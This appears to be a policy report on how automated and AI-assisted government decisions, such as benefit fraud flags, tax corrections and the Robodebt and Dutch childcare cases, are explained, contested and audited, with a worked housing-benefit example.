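People without a chatbot could mostly read the attribution, but they usually drew conclusions it did not support. Among participants who instead saw a curve showing how the score would change with one input, those without a chatbot recognized only 16.4% of the unanswerable questions. The chatbots did not significantly change how easy people found the explanations, so a satisfaction survey would not have shown the improvement.

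The housing claimant could easily make this kind of mistake. Suppose her letter attributes 50 points to the income mismatch and 30 to her recent move. She might subtract 30 from her score of 90 and conclude that the move made no difference, because 60 is still high enough for a suspension. But without the move, she would have scored 40.

A chatbot might prevent that mistake, but some of the improvement among participants who used one may have come from extra practice, since they spent about six minutes longer on the study and had to ask at least ten questions. They also did better on questions that the attribution could answer, so they had not just learned to reply "cannot tell" every time.

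The evidence for counterfactual explanations is weaker than their popularity among lawyers suggests. In *Improving understanding and trust in AI* (2026), participants saw either no explanation, feature importance scores, or one of two kinds of counterfactual. An ordinary counterfactual gives a single alternative value, such as an income of £45,000, while an interval counterfactual gives a range. Only the interval version significantly improved understanding of the model. In the loan experiment in *Exploring the Impact of Explainable AI and Cognitive Capabilities on Users' Decisions* (2025), participants understood counterfactual explanations less well than feature-based ones. The Court of Justice has suggested describing how different data would have changed the result. An agency that does this should therefore test its wording on claimants first.

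None of these experiments concerned a real decision about the participant. *Is This Not Enough?* (2026) examines a system that Canada's government uses to triage visa applications. It argues that official transparency documents often suit auditors, regulators and technical experts better than the people affected. Without access to the logic behind a decision, people compare experiences and form "folk theories" of how the system works. These theories may be right, but an applicant who relies on a wrong one could appeal on a point that played no part in the refusal.

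### Explanations can make wrong decisions more convincing

An explanation that increases trust does harm if the decision is wrong and the person stops questioning it. *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (2026) describes an experiment in which people judged whether a language model's answers were correct. It defines false trust as:

false trust = wrong answers judged correct / all answers judged correct

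People accepted more answers when they could see the model's reasoning or an explanation written afterwards. False trust was much higher with one type of explanation than in the other conditions.

False trust, the share of accepted decisions that are wrong, can understate the harm to claimants. Suppose an agency makes 100 decisions, of which 80 are right. Without an explanation, claimants accept 60 of the right decisions and 8 of the wrong ones, so false trust is 8 out of 68, or 12%. With a persuasive explanation, they accept 76 right decisions and 16 wrong ones. The number of wrong decisions they accept doubles, but false trust rises only to 16 out of 92, or 17%.

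People can still tell good advice from bad to some extent. In *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?*, participants switched to the AI's answer 48% of the time when it was right and 34% of the time when it was wrong. A claimant has better reasons than those participants to resist a wrong decision, since she has money at stake and knows facts that the agency doesn't. She is most at risk of accepting a mistake when she can't check it from memory, such as an error in how the agency calculated her weekly income.

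Explanations may not help much with finding such mistakes. *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability* (2026) calls counterfactuals an inefficient way to detect errors in data or computation. Freiesleben and colleagues add that if the reader's intuition about the case is wrong, comparing it with an explanation reveals nothing about whether the decision was correct. These arguments are theoretical, and the experiments described here did not test whether people could find an error in a decision about themselves.

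### Michigan's unemployment fraud findings

Michigan provides better evidence on real errors. Its automated system, MiDAS, began processing unemployment claims in 2013 and accused tens of thousands of people of fraud. Michigan Public (2016) reported the state auditor's findings that only 8% of the fraud findings survived an appeal and that the state's unemployment agency had never notified many of the accused. According to Open Minds' *Michigan's Automated Unemployment Claims System Wrongly Accused At Least 20,000 Of Fraud* (2017), inadequate notices in 2014 left people unable to appeal in time. FOX 17's *New state audit highlights state unemployment agency's alleged shortcomings* (2016) reports that an April 2016 audit also found that the agency needed to explain its accusations better.

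The agency later reviewed 62,784 cases itself. It reversed 85% of the 40,195 findings that the computer made alone and 44% of the 22,589 that involved an investigator, according to SBAM, a Michigan business association. In all, it withdrew 43,928 accusations.

The reversal rate for fully automated findings was thus almost as high in the agency's own review as on appeal. The two figures may cover somewhat different cases, but they suggest that most people who did not appeal were also innocent, and that the agency would have been wrong to treat their silence as acceptance.

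Many of the mistakes came from averaging workers' quarterly wages. The Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017), published partway through the review of cases involving staff, reported that 72% of the reversals involved this averaging. Suppose a worker earns $6,000 in the first half of a 13-week quarter and then loses her job. Averaging makes her appear to have earned about $460 every week, including the weeks when she truthfully reported no income. A notice that only accused her of hiding earnings would bewilder her. If it also showed the calculation, she could answer with her last payslip.

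It is unknown whether such a notice would have led more people to appeal. The published figures include the results of appeals but not the share of the accused who appealed.

### Do clearer tax notices lead to more challenges?

The U.S. Internal Revenue Service (IRS) sends several million "math error" notices in a typical year, according to the National Taxpayer Advocate's *A Win for Taxpayers* (2025). The Advocate heads an independent office inside the IRS that represents taxpayers' interests. The notices correct apparent mistakes on tax returns, such as wrong sums or missing identification numbers. These checks are much simpler than AI scoring, but the notices show what happens when people have to respond to a computer-generated correction.

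The National Taxpayer Advocate's *2025 Purple Book* (2024) reports that the notices often do not explain the reasons for a change and that some never arrive. Anyone who does not object within 60 days generally loses the right to dispute the change. In 2021 the IRS left that deadline out of about 6.5 million notices (National Taxpayer Advocate, 2024). It later wrote to those taxpayers again and restarted the 60 days.

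As in Michigan, many people who won no correction deserved one. The National Taxpayer Advocate's *Math Error Notices* describes a 2011 study of returns with a missing or incorrect number for a child or other dependent. The IRS eventually canceled 55% of the changes it had made to these returns, and could have identified more than half of those cases from its own data. IRS records would have justified the full refund for 41% of a sample of people who had received neither a refund nor a correction. The Advocate's office estimated that more than 40,000 people may have missed refunds averaging $1,274.

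By February 2022 the IRS had redesigned its notices at the Advocate's request, so that the deadline and the start of the explanation now appear on the first page. There are no reliable figures from before and after the change to show whether clearer notices lead more people to object, or more objections to succeed, because the IRS had rejected a recommendation to track how often it cancels each type of correction. It said its records do not reliably link a cancellation to a particular math error.

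A new law may produce some evidence. U.S. Congress' *Public Law 119–39* (2025) requires the IRS to put more information in math error notices. According to the text on congress.wiki, the new rules apply to notices sent more than a year after enactment, so from late November 2026. People must also be able to ask for a reversal in writing, electronically, by telephone or in person. By May 2027 the IRS must start a trial of sending notices by certified or registered mail, and then report the results to Congress. The trial will test only whether secure delivery helps, so it won't show whether a better explanation does.

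There appear to be no published data on how a clearer explanation of an automated benefit or tax decision affects the number of appeals or their success. An agency that collects such data should not rely on the success rate alone. Suppose it wrongly suspends payments to 1,500 households a year. If 40% of them notice the error, half of those appeal in time, and 80% of the appeals succeed, then 240 households get their payments back. If a clearer letter helps 60% notice the error, the number rises to 360. The success rate is 80% in both cases, so it would not show that the letter had helped 120 more households.

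### What people need besides an explanation

Even with the clearer letter, 1,140 of the 1,500 households would not get their payments back. In *Recommendations for Government Development and Use of Advanced Automated Systems*, Landau, Dempsey and colleagues (2024) argue that people need more than an explanation to contest a decision, and that agencies must plan for contestability when they first consider using a system. Their recommendations followed a workshop with officials, technology companies, researchers and advocates.

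An AI-assisted decision can go wrong because the training data is biased, the software misstates the law, the claimant's own data is false or irrelevant, or an official misreads the output. A system that predicts probabilities will also get some cases wrong even when everyone has done their job properly. The claimant then has no faulty record to point to, so she needs to be able to bring other evidence.

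Landau and colleagues would give her that right. If the law asks whether a treatment is medically necessary, for example, a patient should be able to raise any relevant factor on appeal, including those the software ignores. They also want notices to set out what a person must present to contest the decision, which a description of the model would not cover.

They also propose that the agency test the appeal process on realistic cases before launch, stop contractors from using trade secrecy to block a challenge, and keep records of each version of a system so that it can reproduce a disputed decision. Staff who decide appeals should learn how automated systems fail. The agency should also simplify its procedures, because many low-income people cannot afford a lawyer or take time off work, and free legal services have little capacity.

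The recommendations give less attention to deadlines and to a claimant's access to her own data, though the evidence from Michigan and the IRS suggests that both matter a great deal. *Beyond Explanation* puts more weight on evidence, and treats access to it, a forum, clear standards and effective remedies as just as necessary as explanation. It argues that research and regulation have concentrated on explanation. A reviewer who agrees that the tax record is false but cannot restore the payments has not given the claimant a remedy.

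Making appeals easier gives officials more of them to read. Landau and colleagues raise the possibility of "out-of-control" contestability, in which AI bots flood agencies with submissions, and call for research on it. They also advise agencies to treat a high rate of challenges as a sign of possible flaws, and to be ready to abandon a system that people cannot effectively contest.

A low rate of challenges is hard to interpret, because people who never receive a notice do not appeal. An agency can check whether undisputed decisions are correct by reviewing a random sample of them. In Michigan, where 85% of the fully automated fraud findings proved wrong, a random sample of 20 of those findings would have contained about 17 mistakes.

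## What do courts, auditors and legislatures need to see?

A person whose payments were stopped wants to know why, and a court that hears her appeal has to answer the same question. Oversight bodies often have to find out whether the system is lawful and accurate across all its cases, and whether it treats different groups alike. A random sample of cases could have shown how often Michigan's system was wrong, which nobody could have learned from a single accusation letter.

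### What a single-case explanation leaves out

Suppose the housing agency's fraud model covers 10,000 employees, 10% of whom are committing fraud, and 10,000 self-employed people, 20% of whom are. In both groups, the model flags 60% of the people committing fraud, and 80% of the people it flags are committing fraud. It therefore flags 600 employees correctly and 150 wrongly, and 1,200 self-employed people correctly and 300 wrongly.

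The model flagged 150 of the 9,000 honest employees (1.7%) and 300 of the 8,000 honest self-employed people (3.8%), so an honest self-employed claimant is more than twice as likely to lose her payments. An auditor who examines only the flagged claims will miss this and conclude that the model works equally well for both groups.

The statistician Alexandra Chouldechova showed in 2017 that such a gap follows from a simple identity:

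false positive rate = [p / (1 − p)] × [(1 − PPV) / PPV] × (1 − FNR)

Here p is the share of the group that is committing fraud, PPV is the share of flags that are right, and FNR is the share of fraud that the model misses. If p differs between two groups, an imperfect model cannot have the same PPV, FNR and false positive rate in both. Someone has to decide which kind of equality matters most, and a legislature has a better claim to decide that than a software vendor.

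Even if all 450 wrongly flagged people received faithful explanations of their scores, none of them would learn about this gap. To calculate it, an auditor also needs data on the honest claimants the model did not flag, and the agency has no reason to write to them. The auditor needs results from random checks to estimate how much fraud the model missed.

Similarly, a letter can state that payments are suspended at a score of 60, but not whether the agency considered 80 or how many more honest households it was willing to suspend to catch more fraud. An oversight body needs records of these choices, among other things.

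| Record | What an oversight body can check with it |
|---|---|
| Purpose and legal basis | Whether the law permits this use and this method of calculation |
| Data sources | Whether the agency may use the records, and how often they are wrong |
| Version history | Which model and settings produced a disputed decision |
| Logs of inputs, outputs and overrides | Whether officials corrected the system or simply followed it |
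| Error rates by group | Whether mistakes fall more heavily on some people |
| Threshold choices | How the agency weighed wrongful suspensions against missed fraud |
| Test results, including failures | What the agency knew before launch and after each change |

Auditors can assess government algorithms if they have access to them. In 2022 the Netherlands Court of Audit examined nine algorithms that Dutch public bodies were using and found that only three met all its basic requirements.

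### Robodebt and the missing legal basis

Australia's Robodebt scheme, which ran from 2015 to 2019, used a simple calculation. The government took the income that employers had reported to the tax office, spread it evenly across the fortnights each employer's report covered, and compared the result with what people on benefits had declared. But the law based benefits on a person's actual income in each fortnight.

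Suppose a woman earned $13,000 in the first half of a year, lost her job, and then truthfully reported no income during 13 fortnights on benefits. Averaging her earnings over the whole year gives her an income of $500 in each of those fortnights. If benefits fall by 50 cents for every dollar above $100, she appears to owe $200 a fortnight, or $2,600 in total. The scheme could also add a 10% penalty of $260.

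The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) investigated how this could have continued for so long. Its overview, which appears in Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023), describes officials withholding information from nearly everyone who might have stopped the scheme:

- **Cabinet.** In 2014 government lawyers warned that averaging might not be consistent with the law. The proposal that went to Cabinet in 2015 did not mention averaging and stated, falsely, that the way officials assessed income would not change.
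- **People on benefits.** The debt notices did not explain how the government had calculated the debt. By late January 2017, averaging had produced debts for 99,404 people, 76% of those who had been through the online system.
- **The Ombudsman.** When the Commonwealth Ombudsman investigated in 2017, officials gave him a new legal opinion that supported averaging. They produced the 2014 advice only when he pressed for it, along with an untrue account of why it no longer applied.
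- **The public.** Several members of the Administrative Appeals Tribunal ruled that averaging alone could not prove a debt. The department corrected those individual cases and otherwise ignored the rulings, which was easier because the tribunal did not publish decisions at that level.

The department also had test results. The Attorney-General's Department's *Summary of the Robodebt Royal Commission report* (2023) notes a 2014 analysis in which just over 95% of debts calculated by averaging differed from the amount staff calculated by hand.

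Lawsuits by two women in the Federal Court ended the practice. In the first, *Masterton*, the department recalculated the debt as zero, hoping to end the case before a judge could rule on averaging. But the case led officials to ask the Solicitor-General for advice, and in September 2019 he concluded that averaged income could not establish a debt without further evidence. The government then settled the second case, *Amato*, and the court declared that averaging could not prove a debt. The government later refunded $746 million to about 381,000 people and wrote off $1.751 billion in debts.

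A clear notice might have helped the woman with the $2,600 debt, since she could have replied that she had earned nothing in those fortnights. It is less certain that better explanations would have stopped the scheme. Newspapers were widely reporting wrong debts by January 2017, but the scheme continued for almost three more years. The Ombudsman's April 2017 report helped prolong it. He had decided not to question whether the law permitted averaging, and ministers cited the report as proof that the scheme was lawful.

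The tribunal cases also show that an agency can lose individual appeals, comply with each ruling, and keep using the same method on everyone else. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme therefore recommended publishing important tribunal decisions and attaching legal advice to Cabinet proposals. It also called for a legal duty on officials to assist the Ombudsman, access for experts to business rules and algorithms, and a body to audit automated decisions.

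The government accepted all the recommendations, though some only in principle. Terry Carney is a law professor and former tribunal member whose criticism of averaging influenced one of the rulings against it. He argues in *Access to Welfare Justice after the Robodebt Royal Commission* that the reforms protect individual rights better but do little about the structural causes of such schemes.

### SyRI, a model the judges could not check

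The facts eventually became public in the Robodebt litigation, but the Dutch government lost its case over SyRI (Systeem Risico Indicatie, or system risk indication) without ever revealing how the model worked.

SyRI predicted who was likely to commit benefit, tax or labor law fraud. Public authorities could combine up to 17 broad categories of data for a project, according to OpenGlobalRights, and a private foundation analyzed the data with a risk model. The government kept the model and its risk indicators secret, partly because it feared people would change their behavior to avoid detection. It also had no duty to tell people that SyRI had flagged them.

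A coalition of civil society groups sued over SyRI. According to Human Rights Watch (2020), the government refused at the hearing to disclose meaningful information about how SyRI drew its conclusions, and the judges were not persuaded that the model had to stay secret. On February 5, 2020, the court held that the SyRI legislation violated Article 8 of the European Convention on Human Rights, which protects private life (*SyRI legislation in breach of European Convention on Human Rights*, 2020).

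The judges had no means of checking whether SyRI was inaccurate or discriminatory, so they made no finding on either point. They accepted that it might unintentionally link fraud to poverty or an immigrant background, and held that the legislation lacked adequate safeguards against such risks. The ruling is therefore weak evidence about how well the model worked, though it is a strong precedent against secrecy. A government that will not let anyone verify a system may be unable to justify the system's intrusion into people's private lives. Privacy First, one of the claimants, reports that the government did not appeal, and that Rotterdam and some other municipalities had stopped using SyRI in 2019 under pressure from the lawsuit.

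### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

While the government was defending SyRI, its tax administration was wrongly treating tens of thousands of parents as fraudsters. Parents who had made a small mistake, such as failing to prove they had paid part of their childcare costs, often had to repay an entire year's benefit. Many lost their savings or their homes.

The Dutch tax administration used a self-learning risk model to choose some of the applications that staff would examine. Amnesty International reported in 2021 that the model treated lack of Dutch nationality as a risk factor, and that officials who reviewed a high score received no information about why it was high. The Dutch data protection authority had concluded in 2020 that the tax administration's use of nationality was unlawful and discriminatory.

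Parents often could not find out what they had done wrong. When they asked for their files, some received pages of blacked-out text. Courts decided appeals without all the relevant documents. In 2017, a legal adviser inside the tax administration wrote a memorandum recommending compensation for a group of parents, but Parliament did not learn of it until 2020.

The facts emerged gradually through a lawyer for some of the parents, a 2017 Ombudsman's report, journalists at *Trouw* and RTL Nieuws, and a few persistent members of parliament. A parliamentary inquiry published its report, *Unprecedented Injustice*, in December 2020, and the government resigned the following month.

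Oversight bodies were partly responsible for the scandal. The inquiry criticized parliament for passing a harsh law and the administrative courts for upholding its harsh application. The Council of State, the highest court for such cases, accepted until October 2019 that one mistake could cost a parent the whole benefit. A judge reviewing a single file saw a parent who had in fact failed to document a payment. Only someone who compared many files could notice whom the tax administration had chosen to investigate and how severe the results were. An explanation of the risk score could have revealed the use of nationality, but not the repayment rule, because that rule was not part of the model.

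### Can courts and the public obtain the code?

Courts in Italy, Spain and France have considered how much of a system's logic an agency must disclose. The Italian cases began with a national program that assigned schoolteachers to posts and sent some far from home even though they had ranked above colleagues who got nearer places. In April 2019 the Council of State, Italy's highest administrative court, held that an algorithm used for a public decision must be knowable. The agency must disclose who wrote the algorithm, how they developed it, how it reaches decisions, what priorities it applies and which data it uses. It must also translate the technical formula into the legal rule behind it, so that a judge can review that rule like any other.

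In another ruling that December, the same court added that an algorithm must not be the only basis for a decision and must not discriminate. It also rejected commercial secrecy as an excuse, reasoning that a company that supplies software for the exercise of public power accepts the transparency that comes with it. This goes further than the Texas ruling on teacher scores, where the judge was willing to let the vendor keep its secrets.

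The Spanish case was about BOSCO, a program used to decide who qualifies for a discount on electricity bills. Civio, a foundation that campaigns for open government, found that the program was rejecting some people who were entitled to the discount, and asked for the source code. The government refused, citing intellectual property and security, and two lower courts agreed. In September 2025 the Supreme Court reversed those rulings and ordered the government to give Civio access. The court treated transparency about public algorithms as part of democratic oversight, and did not accept that general concerns about security or intellectual property outweighed it.

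The French Constitutional Council's 2018 limit on algorithms that revise their own rules also helps with oversight. If a system changes itself every night and the agency doesn't keep old versions, the version that rejected a claim in March may no longer exist when a court hears the case in November.

These rulings are most useful for systems that apply fixed rules. Anyone with the right skills can read BOSCO's code, compare it with the law on electricity discounts and find the line that rejects an eligible widow. For a trained model, the code may only describe how to multiply inputs by millions of numbers learned from data. An expert would also need those numbers, the training records and a way to run test cases. For a language model, even these would not reveal a readable rule, so an auditor would learn more by changing the files given to the model and comparing its recommendations.

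Code also leaves out the agency's reasons. An expert who read Robodebt's software would have found the income averaging but not the legal advice against it.

### How American courts review an agency's reasons

US federal courts usually begin with an agency's reasons for a decision rather than the software it used. Under the Administrative Procedure Act, a court must set aside an agency's action if it is "arbitrary, capricious, an abuse of discretion, or otherwise not in accordance with law". In *Motor Vehicle Manufacturers Association v. State Farm* (1983), the Supreme Court held that an agency must examine the relevant data and show a "rational connection between the facts found and the choice made".

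A federal agency has to defend its decision on the grounds it gave at the time, a rule that dates from *SEC v. Chenery* (1943). Suppose an agency ran the housing model, and nobody there considered why a claim scored 90 until the claimant sued. A SHAP attribution that the agency calculated for the lawsuit might be evidence of how the model worked, but it probably would not count as the agency's reasons.

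Courts usually defer to agencies on technical questions, but they expect an agency to explain the models it relies on. In *Owner-Operator Independent Drivers Association v. Federal Motor Carrier Safety Administration* (2007), a federal appeals court struck down parts of a rule on truck drivers' working hours. The agency had not disclosed its method for estimating crash risk in time for the public to comment, and had not explained some important steps in it. The Supreme Court also checked an official explanation against the evidence in *Department of Commerce v. New York* (2019), and found that the government's stated reason for adding a citizenship question to the census did not match how officials had made the decision.

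That case was unusual. Judges normally review the record the agency compiles and presume it is complete. If an agency used a language model to draft its reasons and left the drafts out of the record, a challenger may have no grounds for asking about them.

A recent lawsuit concerns this kind of undisclosed use. On October 1, 2025, the Democracy Forward Foundation, a legal advocacy group, sued four federal agencies in Washington: OPM, the General Services Administration, the Department of Housing and Urban Development and OMB. The group alleges that they missed the legal deadline for answering its requests for records on the use of AI to make and repeal regulations. One example in the complaint is OPM's use of AI to summarize public comments on a proposed rule that would make some civil servants easier to dismiss (Sokler, Hecht and colleagues, 2025, *AI Accountability and Governance in Focus*).

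An agency must consider the significant comments it receives. If officials read only an AI summary that left out a serious objection, a court would need both the summary and the original comments to find the omission. But the lawsuit is about access to records under the Freedom of Information Act, so even a complete victory would not decide whether an agency may use AI in this way.

### Public registers and official audits

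Public registers of AI systems could spare people such lawsuits if agencies fill them in. The UK's Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard covers tools that significantly influence decisions about the public or that deal with the public directly. Each record should describe the tool's purpose, data, performance and risks, and the role of human staff. The government made the standard mandatory for central departments in February 2024, but the House of Commons Public Accounts Committee found that they had published only 33 records by January 2025. The register has since grown, but the mandate did not cover local councils or police forces, which make many of the decisions that affect people most.

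A register may also omit the information an auditor most wants. In December 2024 the public learned that a model for detecting fraud in advance payments of Universal Credit, Britain's main working-age benefit, selected people unevenly by age, disability, marital status and nationality. The finding came from the department's own fairness analysis, which the Public Law Project, a legal charity, had obtained through a freedom of information request. The department had blacked out the details showing which groups fared worse.

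American agencies publish far more entries in their inventories of AI uses, but in December 2023 GAO found incomplete or inaccurate data in 15 of the 20 agency inventories it examined. OMB now asks agencies whether they have tested their deployed high-impact systems, but answering that question doesn't require publishing the results. H.R. 7532 would have added regular outside evaluations and charters listing audits and tests.

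The Council of Europe's Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence, which opened for signature in September 2024, requires countries that join to ensure that agencies document AI systems with the potential to significantly affect human rights. This documentation goes to bodies with legal authority to see it, but to affected persons only "where appropriate and applicable". The convention separately requires that affected persons have enough information to contest a decision that a system made or substantially informed.

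Letting auditors see more than the public answers some common objections to disclosure. An auditor can inspect a fraud model's threshold or a vendor's trade secrets without publishing them, and the claimant can still learn which tax record counted against her. But this arrangement depends heavily on the authorized body. Australia's Ombudsman, one such body, eventually held the 2014 legal advice on Robodebt, yet his report did not question whether averaging was lawful. It therefore seems unwise to restrict too much information to official inspectors, since outsiders such as Civio and the Dutch journalists found faults that official checks had missed.

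Australia is still deciding how to regulate automated decisions. The Attorney-General's Department found 46 laws that allow agencies to automate decisions, only some of which include safeguards. It consulted the public between November 2024 and January 2025. On July 20, 2026, the government announced in *AI Consumer safety priorities* that the Attorney-General would lead work on a framework for federal agencies, to promote "fair, accurate and transparent" decisions. The announcement contains no draft rules or deadline.

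Kate Chaney, an independent member of parliament, introduced her own bill on September 7. On her page about the bill, *Automated Decision-Making (ADM) Bill 2026* (2026), she complains that the framework the royal commission recommended in 2023 "still doesn't exist".

Some narrower rules already apply. The Office of Parliamentary Counsel's *Instructor Guidance Note* (2026) advises departments that a system needs express legislative authority to make an administrative decision itself. When a bill grants that authority, Senate committees check whether any of the decisions require discretion or evaluation, and whether the system might apply fixed criteria to cases that deserve individual judgment. Robodebt never faced this scrutiny because the government did not ask parliament to authorize income averaging.

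From December 10, 2026, privacy policies must also disclose the use of personal information in automated decisions that significantly affect people. According to HopgoodGanim Lawyers' *The looming December 2026 privacy changes*, this duty may extend to AI-assisted decisions that a person signs.

Agencies have been slow to disclose voluntarily that they automate decisions. For *Automated decision making and public reporting under the Freedom of Information Act*, the Office of the Australian Information Commissioner (OAIC) reviewed the websites of 23 agencies with legal authority to automate decisions. Only four disclosed that they did so, and none had published a policy on it. Some of the other 19 may not have used their authority and so had nothing to disclose, but neither the OAIC nor a member of the public could tell which ones from public sources, the only sources the review used.

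A newer dispute suggests the problems an Australian framework would have to address. In November 2025 the government made it mandatory to use a tool that classifies how much support older people receive. iTnews' *Feds move to regulate automated decision-making* reports that human assessors collected the data but could not override the result, and that some people whose health had worsened received lower classifications. The department had 834 requests for internal review, and the Ombudsman opened an investigation. The number of requests alone does not show how often the tool was wrong.

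| Instrument | Who can see the information | Does it provide error rates by group? |
|---|---|---|
| UK transparency records | Anyone | Records should cover performance, but often give little detail |
| US use-case inventories | Anyone, with exceptions such as national security | No; agencies report whether they tested a high-impact system |
| Council of Europe convention | Authorized bodies, and affected persons where appropriate | National law decides |
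| Australia's planned framework | Undecided | Undecided |

### Can software check the reasons an agency gives?

An auditor checking whether an agency's letters state valid legal grounds may have tens of thousands to read. *A Neuro-Symbolic Framework for Legal Accountability in Public-Sector AI* (Sunny and Sivan-Sevilla, 2026) describes a system that could do part of this work. It is "neuro-symbolic" because it combines a neural network, here a language model, with formal logic. Sunny and Sivan-Sevilla first released it in December 2025 and tested it on CalFresh, California's food assistance program.

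The language model, OpenAI's o1, translates each CalFresh regulation into a logical rule and stores it with its legal citation. Under one rule, a household is ineligible if its gross income exceeds the limit for its size. The model then translates the reasons in a notice into the same form. A separate program called a solver checks whether the rules, the facts, the stated reasons and the outcome can all be true together. If they can't, it returns a small set of conflicting rules, so a reviewer knows which regulations to look at.

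In one case, San Diego County stopped a man's benefits because his income was too high. He earned $728.11 a month and received $1,950.30 in unemployment benefits, for a total of $2,678.41, and the system used a limit of $2,082. The solver found the notice consistent with the regulation. When Sunny and Sivan-Sevilla changed the outcome to "eligible" but kept the same reasons, the solver reported a contradiction and cited the correct regulation.

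They repeated this with 50 cases from state appeal hearings, 10 each on income, residency, citizenship, resources and student status. The solver judged 97.7% of the original and reversed versions correctly. All its mistakes concerned student status, where it was right 90% of the time. It was less accurate at identifying which regulation was at fault. On the F1 measure, which combines the share of relevant rules a system finds with the share of the rules it names that are relevant, it scored between 0.51 for income and 0.83 for citizenship. A system that always named the right regulation along with two irrelevant ones would score 0.50.

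The test was fairly easy. A notice that grants benefits because someone's income is too high contradicts itself, and a caseworker would easily spot that. Real notices are more likely to have subtler faults, such as leaving out an exception or citing a rule that has changed. Sunny and Sivan-Sevilla acknowledge that they mainly used cases that turned on a single regulation, and that formal rules cannot fully capture provisions that call for judgment. They also had to reconstruct the notices and facts from hearing decisions because the original files were not available. The language model can also misread a regulation, and that error would affect every notice checked against that regulation.

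Even a perfect version would check only whether the reasons support the outcome, not whether the facts are true. A letter that stops a woman's housing benefit because of another person's tax record would pass, since an income above the limit is a valid ground for refusal. Robodebt's notices contained no explanation, so the solver would have had almost nothing to check, though an auditor could treat the missing explanation as a fault in itself.

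The system might still help auditors sort large numbers of letters and concentrate on those with missing or contradictory grounds. A harder trial would show how far they could rely on it. California publishes its hearing decisions, so researchers could collect notices that judges had found inadequate, mix them with sound ones, and count how many of the inadequate ones the system identifies.

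## Can one explanation serve all three audiences?

A notice can pass a logic check and still be useless to an auditor who wants error rates or a caseworker deciding whether to trust a score. An agency therefore needs several explanations of the same decision and has to keep them consistent.

The most developed official guidance on this is *Explaining decisions made with AI*, by the ICO and The Alan Turing Institute (the UK's national institute for data science and AI). An independent review of the AI industry recommended such a framework in 2017, and the government commissioned the guidance in 2018. The two bodies published it in May 2020 (Hackston, 2021, *Reflecting on the first year of the ‘Explaining decisions made with AI’*).

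### Six types of explanation

The ICO's *What goes into an explanation?* divides explanations into six types, which an organization can combine. The examples below come from the suspended housing claim.

| Type | What it covers | In the housing case |
|---|---|---|
| Rationale | Why the organization reached the decision, in accessible terms | A tax record and a recent move raised the score above 60 |
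| Responsibility | Who built and runs the system, and whom to ask for a human review | The review team's telephone number |
| Data | Which data the organization used, and how | The tax record and the change-of-address form |
| Fairness | Steps taken against bias, and whether the person was treated equitably | How often honest claimants in each group lose payments |
| Safety and performance | Accuracy, reliability, security and robustness | The share of flagged claims that prove fraudulent |
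| Impact | Effects on the person and on society | When payments stop, and how they could resume |

Most types of explanation have a process side, which is evidence that the organization designed and ran the system responsibly, and an outcome side, which concerns one decision. The ICO tells organizations to consider whether they are addressing staff, affected people or auditors. If an official made the decision with AI's help, the organization should also explain how the official reached it.

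The ICO's *What are the contextual factors?* lists audience as one of five considerations, along with the sector, the impact on the person, the type of data and the urgency. Officials should get enough detail to reason from the evidence and recognize the model's limits, and auditors should get whatever their review requires. For affected people, the ICO recommends plain language that meets the needs of the most vulnerable.

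Some of this advice would serve the housing claimant badly. The ICO suggests giving the rationale to people who know the subject, and perhaps favoring contact details or reassurance about safety for people who don't. The claimant knows what she earned, even if she may know nothing about fraud models. Advice elsewhere in the same chapter suits her case much better. There, the ICO recommends data and fairness explanations when a decision uses information about people's circumstances.

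The guidance sets out good practice and has never been a statutory code. According to Rijo (2026), in *UK ICO gives AI agent firms until November 20 to submit evidence*, the ICO put it under review after a new data law passed in June 2025, but in October 2026 still listed it among the guidance it was building on. Since May 2026 the ICO has had a legal duty to write a code on AI and automated decisions, and courts will have to take that code into account. Arnold & Porter, in *The UK ICO’s New Statutory Duty to Produce an AI Code* (2026), does not expect the code to take effect before 2027.

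In its draft *What are the ADM safeguards?* (2026), the ICO interprets the "information about" decisions that Article 22C requires as an explanation of the particular decision, including how the organization reached it and what effect it has. The ICO also recommends systems that can produce an audit trail of the main decision points. Article 22C does not cover AI-assisted decisions with meaningful human involvement, so the 2020 guidance is still the fuller source for those.

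### Three explanations of one suspension

Suppose the housing claimant reported an income of $24,000, and the limit for her household is $30,000. A tax record in her name shows another $9,000. It belongs to someone else, but nobody at the agency knows that yet. Before deciding, the caseworker sees this on her screen:

> This claim scored 90, and we review claims that score 60 or above. Every claim starts at 10. The income mismatch added 30 points, the recent move added 10, and the combination added another 40. Four in five claims with this score prove fraudulent. However, we matched the tax record by name only, and about one suspension in 20 is based on a wrong record. Check the date of birth and employer before you act.

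The caseworker has a long queue and confirms the suspension without checking. The claimant receives this letter:

> We suspended your housing payments on March 3. A tax record in your name shows $9,000 from Harlow Foods that you did not report. Together with the $24,000 you reported, this would put you over the $30,000 limit. Section 12 of the benefit rules lets us suspend payments while we investigate. We chose your claim for review using a computer score based on this record and your recent move. An official then decided to suspend your payments. If this income is not yours, you have until April 2 to call or write to us with your date of birth and the names of your employers. We will check the record within five working days.

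An auditor who selects the case sees a third account:

> We have used model version 2.3 since January 12. The income data came from the annual tax file received on February 1 and were matched by name. The address data came from the claimant's own form. The threshold for flagging is 60. At 40, we would also have flagged people with a mismatch but no recent move, and in tests only three in ten of them were committing fraud. The model wrongly flags 1.7% of honest employees and 3.8% of honest self-employed people. The official confirmed this suspicion after four minutes without opening the full tax record.

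Each reader can catch something different. The caseworker could have stopped the mistake before it did harm, and the claimant can recognize that she never worked for Harlow Foods. Only the auditor can see that the agency matches thousands of people by name and that its officials ignore the warning.

### Checking the explanations against one record

All three explanations should come from a single decision record, which contains the inputs and their sources, the model version, the score, the threshold, the official's actions and the legal ground. The ICO's *Documentation* recommends keeping most of this. It advises organizations to track each version of a model so they can explain how that version led to a decision and why a later version might give a different result.

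An auditor can then trace each sentence of a letter to an entry in the record. Here are some sentences the agency might have used in the claimant's letter:

| Possible sentence | What the record contains | Result |
|---|---|---|
| "A tax record in your name shows $9,000 that you did not report." | The tax file entry, matched by name | Consistent |
| "You earned $9,000 that you did not report." | The same entry, with no check of whose it is | Unsupported |
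| "We reviewed your claim only because of the tax record." | A mismatch without a move scores 40, below the threshold | Contradicted |
| "Your recent move made no difference." | Without the move, the score is 40 | Contradicted |
| "An official checked the tax record before deciding." | The official never opened the full record | Contradicted |

The unsupported sentence is shorter and simpler than the consistent one, so an editor trying to improve the letter could easily introduce it.

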